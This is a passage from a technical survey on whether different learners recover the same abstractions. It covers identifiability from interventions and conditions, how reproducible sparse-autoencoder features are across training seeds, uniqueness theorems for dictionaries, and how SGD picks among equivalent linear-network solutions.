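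Seeing another kind of intervention can only add an unchanged set, which may split a group but never merges two. So if one learner sees every kind of intervention that another sees, each of its groups lies within one of the other's groups. If learner A had also seen new plants arriving without any other intervention, it would have split {humidity, wilting} and kept {light, temperature} together. Two learners' groupings can conflict only if each learner sees a kind of intervention that the other doesn't.

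Nested groupings fit subclaim 1a, that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions, reasonably well, because the learner with the finer grouping can combine its groups to form each of the other's. Learners A and B can't do this for each other. Their abstractions would come from a common stock if it included every possible group of variables, but then the subclaim would rule out very little. The example fits subclaim 1c better, which is about what systems *can* learn, because both learners would find the same four variables if given all the interventions.

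Despite the conflict, each learner can compute the other's latents, and a linear readout with labelled examples could find the temperature in either, so neither knows more than the other. The conflict matters more when somebody wants to act on a learner's concepts. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider concepts that each depend on one block of latents, where changing a concept means setting its whole block to fixed values. They find that a change of representation preserves every causal model built on such blocks if and only if it scrambles latents only within blocks, apart from moving coordinates to new positions.

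Their example has two yes-or-no variables. A second representation keeps the second variable but replaces the first with a variable that is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. Setting the original first variable to 0 then makes the new variable equal to the second one, which doesn't fix either variable in the new representation at a set value. In the greenhouse, setting learner B's block for temperature and humidity changes part of each of learner A's blocks, so A has no whole-block action that matches it.

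When two learners have matching blocks, an intervention on one can be transferred to the other. Zaghw and colleagues did this in a small synthetic experiment with independently trained autoencoders, and the transferred interventions had approximately the intended effects.

### How many conditions a concept needs

Learners often see data from different conditions without any before-and-after pairs. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, study data sets made by filtering, such as all the pictures that look dark red. They define a concept as a linear function of some latent space, so one direction might measure redness and another size. The filtering is noisy, and a picture's chance of passing falls off in a Gaussian curve as its concept value moves away from the desired one.

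They prove that n one-dimensional concepts are typically identifiable, up to order, scale and shift, from the unfiltered data set and n + 1 filtered ones, however many dimensions the latent space has. With 1,000 latent dimensions and 5 concepts of interest, 7 data sets are enough, whereas theorems about recovering all the latents generally require about 1,000. The seven could be the unfiltered data, one data set filtered on each concept alone, and one filtered on all five concepts at different values.

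For any two concepts, some data set must filter on the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. This requirement resembles Li and colleagues' rule that variables which always change together stay in one group.

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with two to four concepts in spaces of three to eight dimensions. The learned concepts explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true ones. They also argue that the training data of large language models are diverse enough to meet their core assumptions, but don't test this.

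This theorem comes closest to subclaim 1a. Suppose one learner has suitable data on colour and size, and another on size and shape. If the world has the form the theorem assumes, both recover size up to scale and shift, even if the rest of their representations have nothing in common.

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu et al., 2026) generalises this kind of result. In its models, a condition, such as an environment or an intervention, determines the distribution of the latents, and the latents generate the observation in the same way under every condition. In the simplest example, condition a multiplies the density of the latent vector c by exp(f(a)·c), up to a constant. The log ratio of the densities under conditions a and a₀ is then (f(a) − f(a₀))·c plus a constant.

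Taking the ratio of the data's densities under two conditions cancels the factors they share, much as subtracting the pivot does in the proof for classifiers. If two learners match the data under every observed condition, their latents must give the same ratios. When the differences f(a) − f(a₀) span all the dimensions, the latents agree up to an invertible linear map and a shift. If the differences span only some directions, the theorem determines the latents only along those directions, and they may differ in almost any way along the others. The observed conditions therefore have the same role as the possible answers in a softmax classifier.

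Two learners may also agree under every condition they have seen but disagree under a new one. Yi and colleagues point out that with no restriction on f, f(a) can stay the same for the observed conditions and change freely elsewhere. Causal structure can prevent this. If two interventions target different variables and leave all other rules unchanged, learners that agree about each intervention separately must also agree about the two together.

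### Whether a shared world gives learners similar interventions

Physical constraints are the same for every learner. Nobody can move a cup's handle without moving its bowl, so every learner that sees cups move will group the two positions together. A learner doesn't need to act itself, because it can get its pairs by watching somebody else, even without knowing what that person meant to change. A person and a network trained on videos of people could therefore see much the same interventions.

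Learners can also use changes that aren't interventions. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that 30 earlier identifiability results are special cases of one principle. A learner can recover a block of latents, up to mixing within the block, if the learner knows which data sets share some property of the block, such as its exact values or its distribution, and if mixing in any other latent would destroy that property. A change of season can therefore work as well as an experiment. A learner usually still needs causal assumptions to recover the arrows between blocks.

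Other changes depend on a learner's tools or on its designers. Two gardeners in the same greenhouse, one with a humidifier and one with only an air conditioner, can get data as different as those of learners A and B. Li and colleagues also count engineers' alterations to pictures for self-supervised training as interventions. Animals rarely see the world change in these ways, so the networks' groupings may partly reflect the engineers' choices.

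Ordinary video is also a poor match for the pairs the theorems assume. Brehmer and colleagues note that successive frames are unlikely to show exactly the same system before and after one intervention, with all other noise held fixed. Whether the theorems hold approximately for such data is an open question. They would have to for shared experience to give people and networks the same variables.

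## Sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same model

People who ask whether a network has the concept "dog" usually mean a single feature that is active when the input involves a dog. Linear identifiability doesn't guarantee that two learners share such a feature, and interventions can separate latents only if the data contain suitable changes. Researchers who study the insides of language models mostly assume instead that only a few of a network's many concepts matter for any one input.

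### Rewriting activations with a few entries

A *sparse autoencoder* applies this assumption to a network that somebody has already trained. At a chosen layer, the network turns each token of text into a vector x of, say, 768 activations. The autoencoder has a *dictionary* of perhaps 32,768 directions in the same 768-dimensional space, and it approximates x by a weighted sum of a few of them. The version called TopK works like this:

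1. The encoder computes a score for every dictionary entry, which is the inner product of x with a vector belonging to that entry, plus a constant.
2. It keeps the k highest scores, for example k = 64, and sets all the others to zero. The result is the *code* of x.
3. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its score, adds up the results and adds a constant vector.
4. Training adjusts all these vectors to reduce the squared distance between x and the reconstruction.

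An older version, ReLU, sets only negative scores to zero and adds a penalty on the sum of the scores to the training loss. To find out what an entry stands for, researchers read the passages where it is active, or have a language model read them and write a description.

Sparsity can remove the linear ambiguity in principle. Suppose every input involves exactly one of two concepts, so its code is (a, 0) or (0, b). If a learner replaces the two latents with their sum and difference, the codes become (a, a) and (b, −b), and both latents are active on every input. A learner whose model class allows only one active latent per input cannot use these codes. The data points form a cross, and its arms determine the axes, much as the corners of a square do in ICA. This can work even when there are more concepts than dimensions. Three concepts in a plane give three lines through the origin, and a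 three-entry dictionary can describe every point with a single entry only if one entry lies along each line.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

If two concepts can be active at once, the data fill planes instead of lines. Inputs with dogs and grass lie in one plane, and inputs with dogs and cars in another. The planes meet along the direction for dogs, so the data still determine that direction. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved uniqueness for any number k of active entries. Their conditions are:

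- every data point is a weighted sum of at most k out of m true entries;
- no two different codes with at most k active entries give the same data point (the *spark condition*), which means that any 2k entries are linearly independent;
- the data include enough points for every combination of k entries, with varied weights;
- the learner also uses m entries, at most k of them per point, and reconstructs every point exactly.

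The learner's dictionary then equals the true one up to order and scale. A 2006 proof by Aharon and colleagues had also put conditions on the learner's dictionary, which Hillar and Sommer showed to be unnecessary. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Take data points that all use the same k true entries. They lie in a k-dimensional subspace, which is a plane if k is 2.
2. The learner may use different entries for different points in this plane. But m entries allow only so many combinations of k, so if there are enough points, at least k of them have the same combination in the learner's dictionary.
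3. With sufficiently varied weights, any k of the points determine the plane. The learner's k entries must therefore span the same plane.
4. This is true for every combination of true entries, so both dictionaries have the same planes. A combinatorial argument then shows that the entries, which lie where planes meet, also match.

The second step calls for far more data than the roughly one billion tokens researchers typically use to train sparse autoencoders, because there are more than 10^180 ways to choose 64 entries out of 16,384. The amount it calls for is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) shows that if the dictionary has only as many entries as there are dimensions, a number of random samples proportional to n log n suffices, where n is the number of dimensions. Sparse autoencoders usually have many times more entries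 than dimensions, so this result doesn't cover them.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the theorem to imperfect reconstruction. If every reconstruction is within a small enough distance ε of its data point, the learner's entries are within a constant times ε of the true ones, after reordering and rescaling. A small KL divergence between classifiers gives no such guarantee. The paper also shows that the data don't need to contain every combination. Roughly, it is enough that each entry is the only one shared by all the combinations that contain it, which resembles the rule by which Li and colleagues recover single latents from interventions. If the learner's dictionary is somewhat too large, it still contains part of the true one.

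Almost every dictionary satisfies the spark condition if the space has at least 2k dimensions. Here 2k is 128 and the space has 768 dimensions. But real dictionaries are not random, and checking the condition for a particular one is NP-hard.

### The same network, two random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested how far real autoencoders agree. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random initial weights.

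The order of the entries is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match them across the two dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 entries on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

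The similarities fell into two clusters, close matches and clear misses, so the result doesn't depend much on the threshold. Training more autoencoders increased the share of matched features only slowly. With nine, about 35% of one dictionary's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Features that recurred were easier to describe on average, but some that were easy to describe appeared only once. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to the feature paired with it in the other dictionary was 0.10.

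Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries and more active entries reduced it. ReLU autoencoders overlapped more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity, and earlier studies of small ReLU autoencoders had found over 90% of features in both runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They used dictionaries of 16,384 entries and trained 96 autoencoders in their main set-up. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain an entry whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own, and unstable if at most 5% do.

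| Sparsity method | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each entry) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

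The most reproducible method reconstructs the activations worst, so a researcher can't take agreement between runs as a sign that a dictionary describes the network well. The trade-off isn't strict, since JumpReLU reconstructs nearly as well as TopK with about a third as many unstable features.

### Why the dictionaries disagree

Both autoencoders describe the same network, so differences in what the network learned can't explain their disagreement. One possible explanation is that the conditions for uniqueness fail. Activations may not be sums of a few entries, and the TopK autoencoders above leave about a tenth of the variance unexplained. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that most sparse autoencoders also allow only positive weights, so a concept that varies in two opposite directions needs two entries.

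The spark condition can fail too. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that runs will agree on the 20, and each run can divide up the plane differently.

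Paulo and Belrose favour another explanation, that training stops at different solutions. The loss of a sparse autoencoder has many local optima, and which one training reaches depends on the starting point. They suggest that TopK's abrupt cut-off between kept and discarded scores may make this worse. More training helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at around 8%.

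*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations in a theorem. An autoencoder trained on a fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it if both have the same objective, the loss on the sample approaches the expected loss, training approaches the best fit, and all the best fits have the same features, ignoring their order. The last condition is identifiability, which the theorem assumes.

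In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on the language model Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoders trained on far fewer tokens reconstructed almost as well as a reference trained on 500 million, but matching its features took much more training. For BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, the share of features that closely matched the reference was 2% after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. These figures may overstate how much the data determine the features. Two of the three matched pairs the paper describes have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights.

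The remaining explanation is that the dictionaries divide the same content differently. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the spaces that features span. The main directions of one run's unstable features accounted well for the unstable features of other runs, so the features differ between runs but lie in much the same space. Unstable features also matter less, since removing four times as many of them as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features were often about fragments of words, while those of stable features were more often about phrases.

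This reply is weaker than it may seem. The unstable features occupy a region whose effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable features. Two runs that agree only on such a region can still differ by a linear map within it, so for these features sparsity has confined the linear ambiguity to the region but not removed it. The synthetic data show that shared planes can produce this pattern, but not that they do so in GPT-2, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge.

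The most useful control was a GPT-2 with random weights. Autoencoders trained on its activations had very few stable features, although a language model could still write descriptions that predicted when the features were active. So the stable features of the trained GPT-2 reflect something it learned, and a convincing description of a feature is no evidence that it would reappear if the autoencoder were trained again.

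### Frequent features and large dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that a network has one true set of features. They prove that if the activations are sums of at most K true features in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary can describe them with fewer active entries per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active entries for some inputs. For example, someone whose only words were "sidewalk-tree" and "no-sidewalk" would need both to describe a tree without a sidewalk.

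They also consider dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. Such a dictionary recovers any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of the features that don't fit. Different runs should therefore agree on common features and differ on rare ones. The number of features with this guarantee grows more slowly than the dictionary, so the share that two runs have in common could fall as the dictionary grows.

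Peng and colleagues tested this on two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, overlapped by at most 15% and usually by about 1%.

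These results weaken the claim that a larger dictionary simply replaces broad features with narrower ones. In one test, the feature for words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had as many active entries as the largest, so too few active entries may have caused it. Peng and colleagues recommend larger dictionaries, with more active entries where necessary, but in Paulo and Belrose's experiments both changes reduced the overlap between seeds. The experiments used different kinds of models and tested different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Repeating the seed experiment on the embedding models would show whether the theory also explains disagreement between seeds.

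### One theorem for many guarantees

Uniqueness results for sparse dictionaries and for ICA have separate proofs, but Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, derive both from a single meta-theorem. Their models have two parts, a distribution over concepts and a mixing rule that turns concepts into activations. Suppose that two models in the same class produce the same distribution of activations. Under the theorem's assumptions, a one-to-one map then turns one model's concepts into the other's, and this map must pass two tests:

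- applied to an allowed distribution over concepts, it gives another allowed distribution;
- switching from one allowed mixing rule to another can cancel its effect on the activations.

The concepts are identifiable if only harmless maps pass both tests. In linear ICA, every invertible linear map passes the mixing test, but only reorderings and sign changes also pass the test on distributions. For sparse dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition, the mixing test alone rules out everything except reordering and rescaling.

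The theorem assumes unlimited data and a continuous mixing function that maps different sets of concepts to different activations, though its output may contain known kinds of noise. In the sparse case, every combination of k concepts must also have a positive probability. Ordinary sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee, because their design doesn't enforce the spark condition. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking after training whether the condition holds.

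Applying the theorem to a trained network would require showing that its activations are sparse sums and that an autoencoder reproduces them almost exactly. It would be harder still to show that every combination of concepts occurs, because some concepts never occur without others. For example, an input about jazz is also about music. Peng and colleagues show that one can then subtract any positive multiple of the music direction from the jazz direction and compensate by giving "music" a larger weight whenever "jazz" is active. The directions are therefore no longer unique, but each entry is still active on the same inputs. Two such dictionaries contain the same concepts if a concept is identified with the inputs that activate it, but not if it is identified with a direction.

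A unique dictionary is useful only if training finds it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimise the autoencoder's loss when they are so sparse that almost every input has only one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) introduces a new training algorithm and proves that it recovers the features under a particular statistical model of the activations. Neither result covers ordinary training on a real language model.

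### Comparing the concepts of two networks

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, ask what it means for the dictionaries of two networks to match. Suppose that both networks process the same input, with activations x₁ and x₂, and that each has its own sparse autoencoder. Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish two properties:

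- *translation*: encoding x₁ with the first autoencoder and decoding the result with the second gives x₂;
- *concept consistency*: the two autoencoders give the input the same code, entry by entry.

Each property can hold for every input or only in distribution. The weaker version can be misleading, because two networks' codes could have the same distribution, like the original and the rotated Gaussian factors, without agreeing on any single input.

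If both autoencoders reconstruct perfectly, and no two codes decode to the same activations, translation and concept consistency are equivalent. Translation means that the second decoder turns the code of x₁ into x₂, and it also turns the code of x₂ into x₂, so the two codes must be equal. But a dictionary with more entries than dimensions always has different codes that decode to the same vector. Only a spark condition can rule this out among sparse codes, so the equivalence depends on the same assumption as uniqueness. In experiments, autoencoders trained for one property did not reliably have the other.

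Objectives that compared only distributions also failed to match individual inputs on real embeddings, but adding known pairs for 1% of the data fixed this. Dhimoila and colleagues then trained autoencoders for several of these properties at once, which matched or outperformed specialised methods. A study with human judges supported their measure of alignment. The judges saw images that strongly activated an entry in one network and tried to pick out the images for the corresponding entry in the other. They did better when the autoencoders had scored well on the measure.

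Such a match is limited evidence for the Universality Hypothesis, for two reasons. The framework assumes that independently trained networks recover the same concepts, which is much of what the hypothesis claims. Joint training also pushes the dictionaries together, so success shows that one set of concepts *can* describe both networks, though separate autoencoders might have learned others. Comparing separately trained autoencoders avoids this second problem, but the natural baseline is then the overlap between two dictionaries for the same network. If those dictionaries share only 42% of their features, a similar figure for two different networks may be as high as the method can measure.

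## How training picks among equally good linear networks

Networks that make the same predictions can have representations that differ by any invertible linear map, yet the representations of trained networks are often more alike than that. Marconato and colleagues suggested that the training algorithm may favour some of these equivalent models. Researchers have since proved versions of this idea for linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly.

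The standard training algorithm is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). It computes the loss on a few randomly chosen examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers this loss, and repeats. The *learning rate* sets the size of the step. *Implicit regularisation* is a preference among solutions that comes from the training method, not from the loss.

### A network made of matrices

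Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study a *deep linear network*, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of trainable weights. They place it between two fixed invertible matrices, which stand in for the rest of a larger network:

f(x) = M_out W_D ⋯ W₂ W₁ M_in x.

The labels are y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is noise independent of x, and the loss is the squared error. Two such networks may differ in depth, width and their fixed matrices. Each may also receive the inputs as Zx, with its own invertible matrix Z. This is a simple model of one network trained on pictures and another trained on captions of the same scenes.

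A two-layer example shows how much the loss leaves open. Suppose that there are two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the labels are the same two numbers plus independent noise of variance 1. Leave out the fixed matrices. The best a network can do is to reproduce its inputs, and here are two ways:

- the *plain* network passes both inputs on unchanged, so its hidden layer is (x₁, x₂);
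- the *stretched* network multiplies x₁ by 3 in the first layer and divides it by 3 in the second, so its hidden layer is (3x₁, x₂).

The two networks have the same outputs and the same loss, but an input can have a different nearest neighbour in each hidden layer. In the plain network's hidden layer, the input (0, 0) is 1 away from (1, 0) and 2 away from (0, 2), so (1, 0) is nearer. In the stretched network's hidden layer, the distances are 3 and 2, so (0, 2) is nearer.

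Any invertible matrix T can replace the stretch, since one layer can apply T and the next can undo it. T preserves the relative distances between hidden representations only if it is a rotation or reflection, perhaps with a uniform change of scale. Almost no invertible matrices meet this condition, so almost all the global minima of the loss differ from one another in these distances.

### The implicit penalty of stochastic gradient descent

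Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, compare a step of SGD with a smooth descent. A straight step of finite length doesn't end where a smooth descent would, because the slope changes along the way. To reach the same point, the smooth descent has to follow a slightly different loss. To first order in the learning rate η, this is

loss + (η/4) × (average squared length of the gradient),

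where the average runs over the small batches of examples.

At the best fit, the gradient averaged over all examples is zero. Individual examples still have nonzero gradients because the labels are noisy. These gradients are larger in some solutions than in others, so the penalty can differ between solutions with the same loss.

In the two-layer example, let the hidden layer be (a·x₁, b·x₂), so that the second layer divides by a and b. The squared gradient on a single example is then 8(a² + b² + 1/a² + 1/b²) on average. The terms a² and b² come from the second layer's gradient, which grows with the hidden activations. The other two come from the first layer's gradient, which grows with the second layer's weights. This average is 32 for the plain network and about 89 for the stretched one. No solution has an average below 32, and the only others that reach 32 are rotations and reflections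 of the plain network.

If another network learns the same task with x₁ recorded in units that make it nine times as large, the penalty becomes 8(a² + b²) + 328(1/a² + 1/b²), which is lowest when a and b are both 2.53. The hidden layer is then 2.53 times (x₁, x₂), again up to a rotation or reflection. The first layer has undone the change of units, so the hidden layer matches the plain network's except for the overall scale.

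Ziyin and Chuang's proof for the general case goes as follows:

1. Take two neighbouring layers of a network that fits as well as possible. Stretch the output of the earlier layer in some direction and undo the stretch in the later one. The predictions stay the same, but one layer's gradients shrink while the other's grow, so a single amount of stretching minimises the penalty.
2. At the minimum, the two layers' gradients therefore balance in every direction. Because the noise doesn't depend on the inputs, the balance condition separates into a factor for the inputs and a factor for the noise.
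3. Let Σ_x and Σ_ε be the covariances of the inputs and the noise. Take the map from the original inputs x to the hidden layer, multiply it on the input side by √Σ_x, and call the result P. Take the map from the hidden layer to the outputs, multiply it on the output side by √Σ_ε, and call the result Q. The balance condition makes PPᵀ proportional to QᵀQ, and the perfect fit makes QP equal to √Σ_ε V √Σ_x.
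4. These two equations determine P up to a rotation or reflection and an overall scale. They contain V and the two covariances, but not the fixed matrices, Z, the depth or the width. Every hidden layer of every such network has to satisfy them.

So any hidden layer of one network matches any hidden layer of another, whatever their depths and widths, provided both are wide enough to represent V. Ziyin and colleagues tested this by scrambling images of handwritten digits with random linear maps and independently training pairs of six-layer networks on them. Every pair of layers became perfectly aligned, both in linear networks and in networks with a nonlinear function (tanh) between the layers.

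The theorem covers the networks that minimise the penalised loss, but doesn't show that SGD reaches them. It also predicts more agreement than one finds in practice. The middle layers of these networks all match because they only rotate what they receive, whereas Roeder and colleagues found that the last layers of different GPT-2 models were much more alike than the earlier ones.

### Where the agreement breaks

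Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to lose the perfect match:

- *Weight decay.* This common addition to the loss penalises large weights. If weight decay decides between the solutions instead of the gradient penalty, the network that sees x₁ nine times enlarged ends up with the hidden layer (3x₁, x₂), like the stretched network.
- *Infinitely small steps.* Smooth descent on the original loss has no gradient penalty. The difference between W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} and W_iW_iᵀ then never changes during training, so the representation depends on the initial weights.
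- *Transformed labels.* If one network has to predict 9y₁ instead of y₁, its hidden layer becomes proportional to (9x₁, x₂). Ziyin and Chuang say that nobody has yet tested this prediction in experiments.
- *Incomplete solutions.* Training can stall at a saddle point, where the network has learned only part of V.
- *Different information.* Each network may see features that the other doesn't, and the labels may depend on them.
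- *Instability.* The loss can curve so sharply around the matching solution that SGD's steps overshoot and can't settle there.

The proof also requires prediction errors to be independent of the input. Language would violate this, because the next word is almost certain in some contexts and very uncertain in others.

Two learners may agree even if their inputs come in different forms, such as measurements from different instruments, but only if they predict the same quantities on the same scale.

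Without noise in the labels, the penalty is zero at every perfect fit, so it doesn't favour any of them. Training may still favour some, as Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) show in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*. They train a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, to learn a linear function from noise-free examples. With four or more units, infinitely many settings of the weights fit perfectly, and SGD doesn't move if it starts at any of them. But from very small initial weights, SGD turns every unit towards the direction of the true function or its exact opposite.

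How much each unit contributes still depends on its initial weights. This hardly affects the distances between the network's representations of inputs, because units whose weights point in the same direction respond to the same inputs, and their total strength ends up nearly the same in every run. Two runs would therefore produce nearly the same distances, even though their individual units would differ.

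### Two runs of a linear autoencoder

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, ask when two training runs of one model agree. Their first theorem on training concerns a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input x to a few latents Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. The best reconstruction keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This determines the product WE but not its two factors, since for any invertible matrix V, the encoder VE and the decoder WV⁻¹ give the same reconstruction.

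Under smooth descent, the quantity C = EEᵀ − WᵀW, where E is the encoder and W is the decoder, keeps its initial value. Each eigenvalue λ of C multiplies squared lengths along one direction in the latent space by (λ + √(λ² + 4))/2. An eigenvalue of 1.5 doubles them, and −1.5 halves them. Two runs with independent random starts therefore have different distances with probability 1, and more data doesn't remove the difference. With weight decay, all the best solutions for a sample have the same distances. The same is true with *tied weights*, where the decoder is the transpose of the encoder. Small initial weights make the distances nearly the same across runs, because C then starts near zero.

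Shi and colleagues tested this on 16-dimensional inputs with four latents. The table shows how many of 500 pairs of runs agreed within a set tolerance when the networks trained on the exact distribution, which simulates unlimited data. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a similarity score that equals 1 if two representations differ at most by a rotation and a change of scale.

| Training method | Ten nearest neighbours | Relative distances | CKA |
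|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no weight decay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SGD on small batches | 164 | 12 | 322 |
| Adam, which adapts the step for each weight | 13 | 0 | 172 |
| Weight decay, tied weights or small initial weights | at least 488 | at least 488 | at least 488 |

Under every method, almost all pairs of runs passed a weaker test of whether their two sets of latents span the same directions of the data. So the runs retained the same information but stretched it differently.

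SGD didn't produce reliable agreement here, but this doesn't contradict Ziyin and Chuang. Their theorem assumes errors that are independent of the input, whereas an autoencoder's error is the part of the input it failed to reconstruct. The opposite results for weight decay are also compatible, because the solution that weight decay picks depends on how the data is transformed. Shi and colleagues' runs receive data in the same form, so weight decay picks the same solution each time. Ziyin and Chuang's networks receive differently transformed data, so the solution can differ.

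### Two contrastive objectives

Shi and colleagues' other theorem on training compares two learners with different objectives. In their model, inputs come in pairs. Two inputs x and x′ have a similarity K(x, x′), which is 1 if they are identical, and they occur together exp(K(x, x′)/t)/Z times as often as they would by chance, where t and Z are constants. Both learners map each input to a vector of length 1, and they learn only from these pairs.

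One learner uses InfoNCE, the loss behind SimCLR and contrastive predictive coding. Its best solution depends on the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio, so it recovers K itself. The other learner uses the spectral contrastive loss, whose best solution fits the ratio directly. Once its vectors are scaled to length 1, their similarities are exp((K − 1)/t). A squared distance of D in the InfoNCE learner is therefore 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the spectral learner.

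This function always increases, so both learners rank pairs of inputs by distance in the same order and agree on nearest neighbours. But it flattens out at large distances. With t = 0.3, two pairs with squared distances of 0.3 and 1.2 in the InfoNCE learner have squared distances of 0.79 and 1.73 in the spectral learner, so the ratio between them falls from 4 to 2.2. More data doesn't remove this difference, because each learner converges to its own solution.

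Shi and colleagues simulated a world of 256 inputs and computed the best solution for each learner from samples of increasing size. They then checked whether the two learners in each of 96 pairs ranked all the distances among eight of the inputs identically. No pair did with 268 million examples, 94 did with 17 billion, and all did with about a trillion. Even then, no pair agreed on relative distances, but the remaining difference was below 0.001 after the researchers undid the function above.

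### Predictions that failed in trained networks

Shi and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on small pictures, after writing down their predictions. The contrastive result did not hold. At 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of an InfoNCE network and a spectral network disagreed even about nearest neighbours. They shared on average 31% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 72% for two InfoNCE networks and 64% for two spectral ones, though 31% is still far above the 0.5% expected by chance. If the networks had differed only by an increasing function of distance, fitting such a function would have removed all the difference that remained after a linear rescaling, but it removed 15%.

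Two InfoNCE networks with different values of t also differed by more than the change of scale that the theory predicts when its premises hold. These networks violate the premises in several ways. For example, their embeddings have 128 dimensions, far fewer than the number of possible pictures, and each altered copy of a picture has only one partner.

For the autoencoder theorem, Shi and colleagues used classifiers whose last two layers are matrices, M followed by W, with nine coordinates in between. Several predictions about these nine coordinates failed too:

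- Without weight decay, pairs of runs were supposed to disagree about nearest neighbours. At 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed, though the tolerance was loose enough to allow 84% of the neighbours to differ.
- Small initial weights were supposed to make runs agree about as often as weight decay does. On relative distances, 82 of 96 pairs agreed with small initial weights and all 96 with weight decay.
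- Smooth descent on the last two layers, starting from small or balanced weights, was supposed to give reliable agreement on distances. It mostly didn't.

The theorem was right about one effect of weight decay. Without weight decay, the nine coordinates differed more between runs than the networks' outputs did, and adding it removed this excess on relative distances. But the excess was small, because the networks had learned different functions. Without weight decay, the outputs of two runs shared only 19% of their ten nearest neighbours. The theorem covers only the choice between solutions with equal predictions, so it can't explain why the predictions differed.

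### Learners with a different training method

In the linear examples, a linear readout can recover x₁ from every global minimum, including the plain network and the stretched one. The training method therefore doesn't affect whether a learner has this information, but it determines which inputs lie close together. This matters for abstractions if a concept is a cluster of similar inputs, and much less if a concept is anything a linear readout can find. Even Ziyin and Chuang's perfect match allows any rotation, so it doesn't support subclaim 1b, which requires roughly discrete abstractions.

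A match between two networks both trained with SGD is therefore weaker evidence for the Universality Hypothesis than it looks. The representation in Ziyin and Chuang's theorem reflects the world, because it depends on the true relation V and on how the inputs and the noise vary. But SGD's penalty determines how these affect the distances between inputs in the representation. A learner with weight decay instead of this penalty could fit the data equally well and arrange the inputs differently.

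The agreement theorem of Ziyin and colleagues is hardest to apply to brains. It assumes a single learning rate for all weights, but they point out that many biologically plausible learning rules can be described as gradient descent with a matrix learning rate, which lets weights learn at different speeds. Adam also fits this description. They note that a general matrix rate would break the rotational symmetry of the penalty. Ziyin and Chuang leave open how far their result extends to other learning algorithms. For the theorem to apply, a brain would also have to predict the same quantities as the network, on the same scale.

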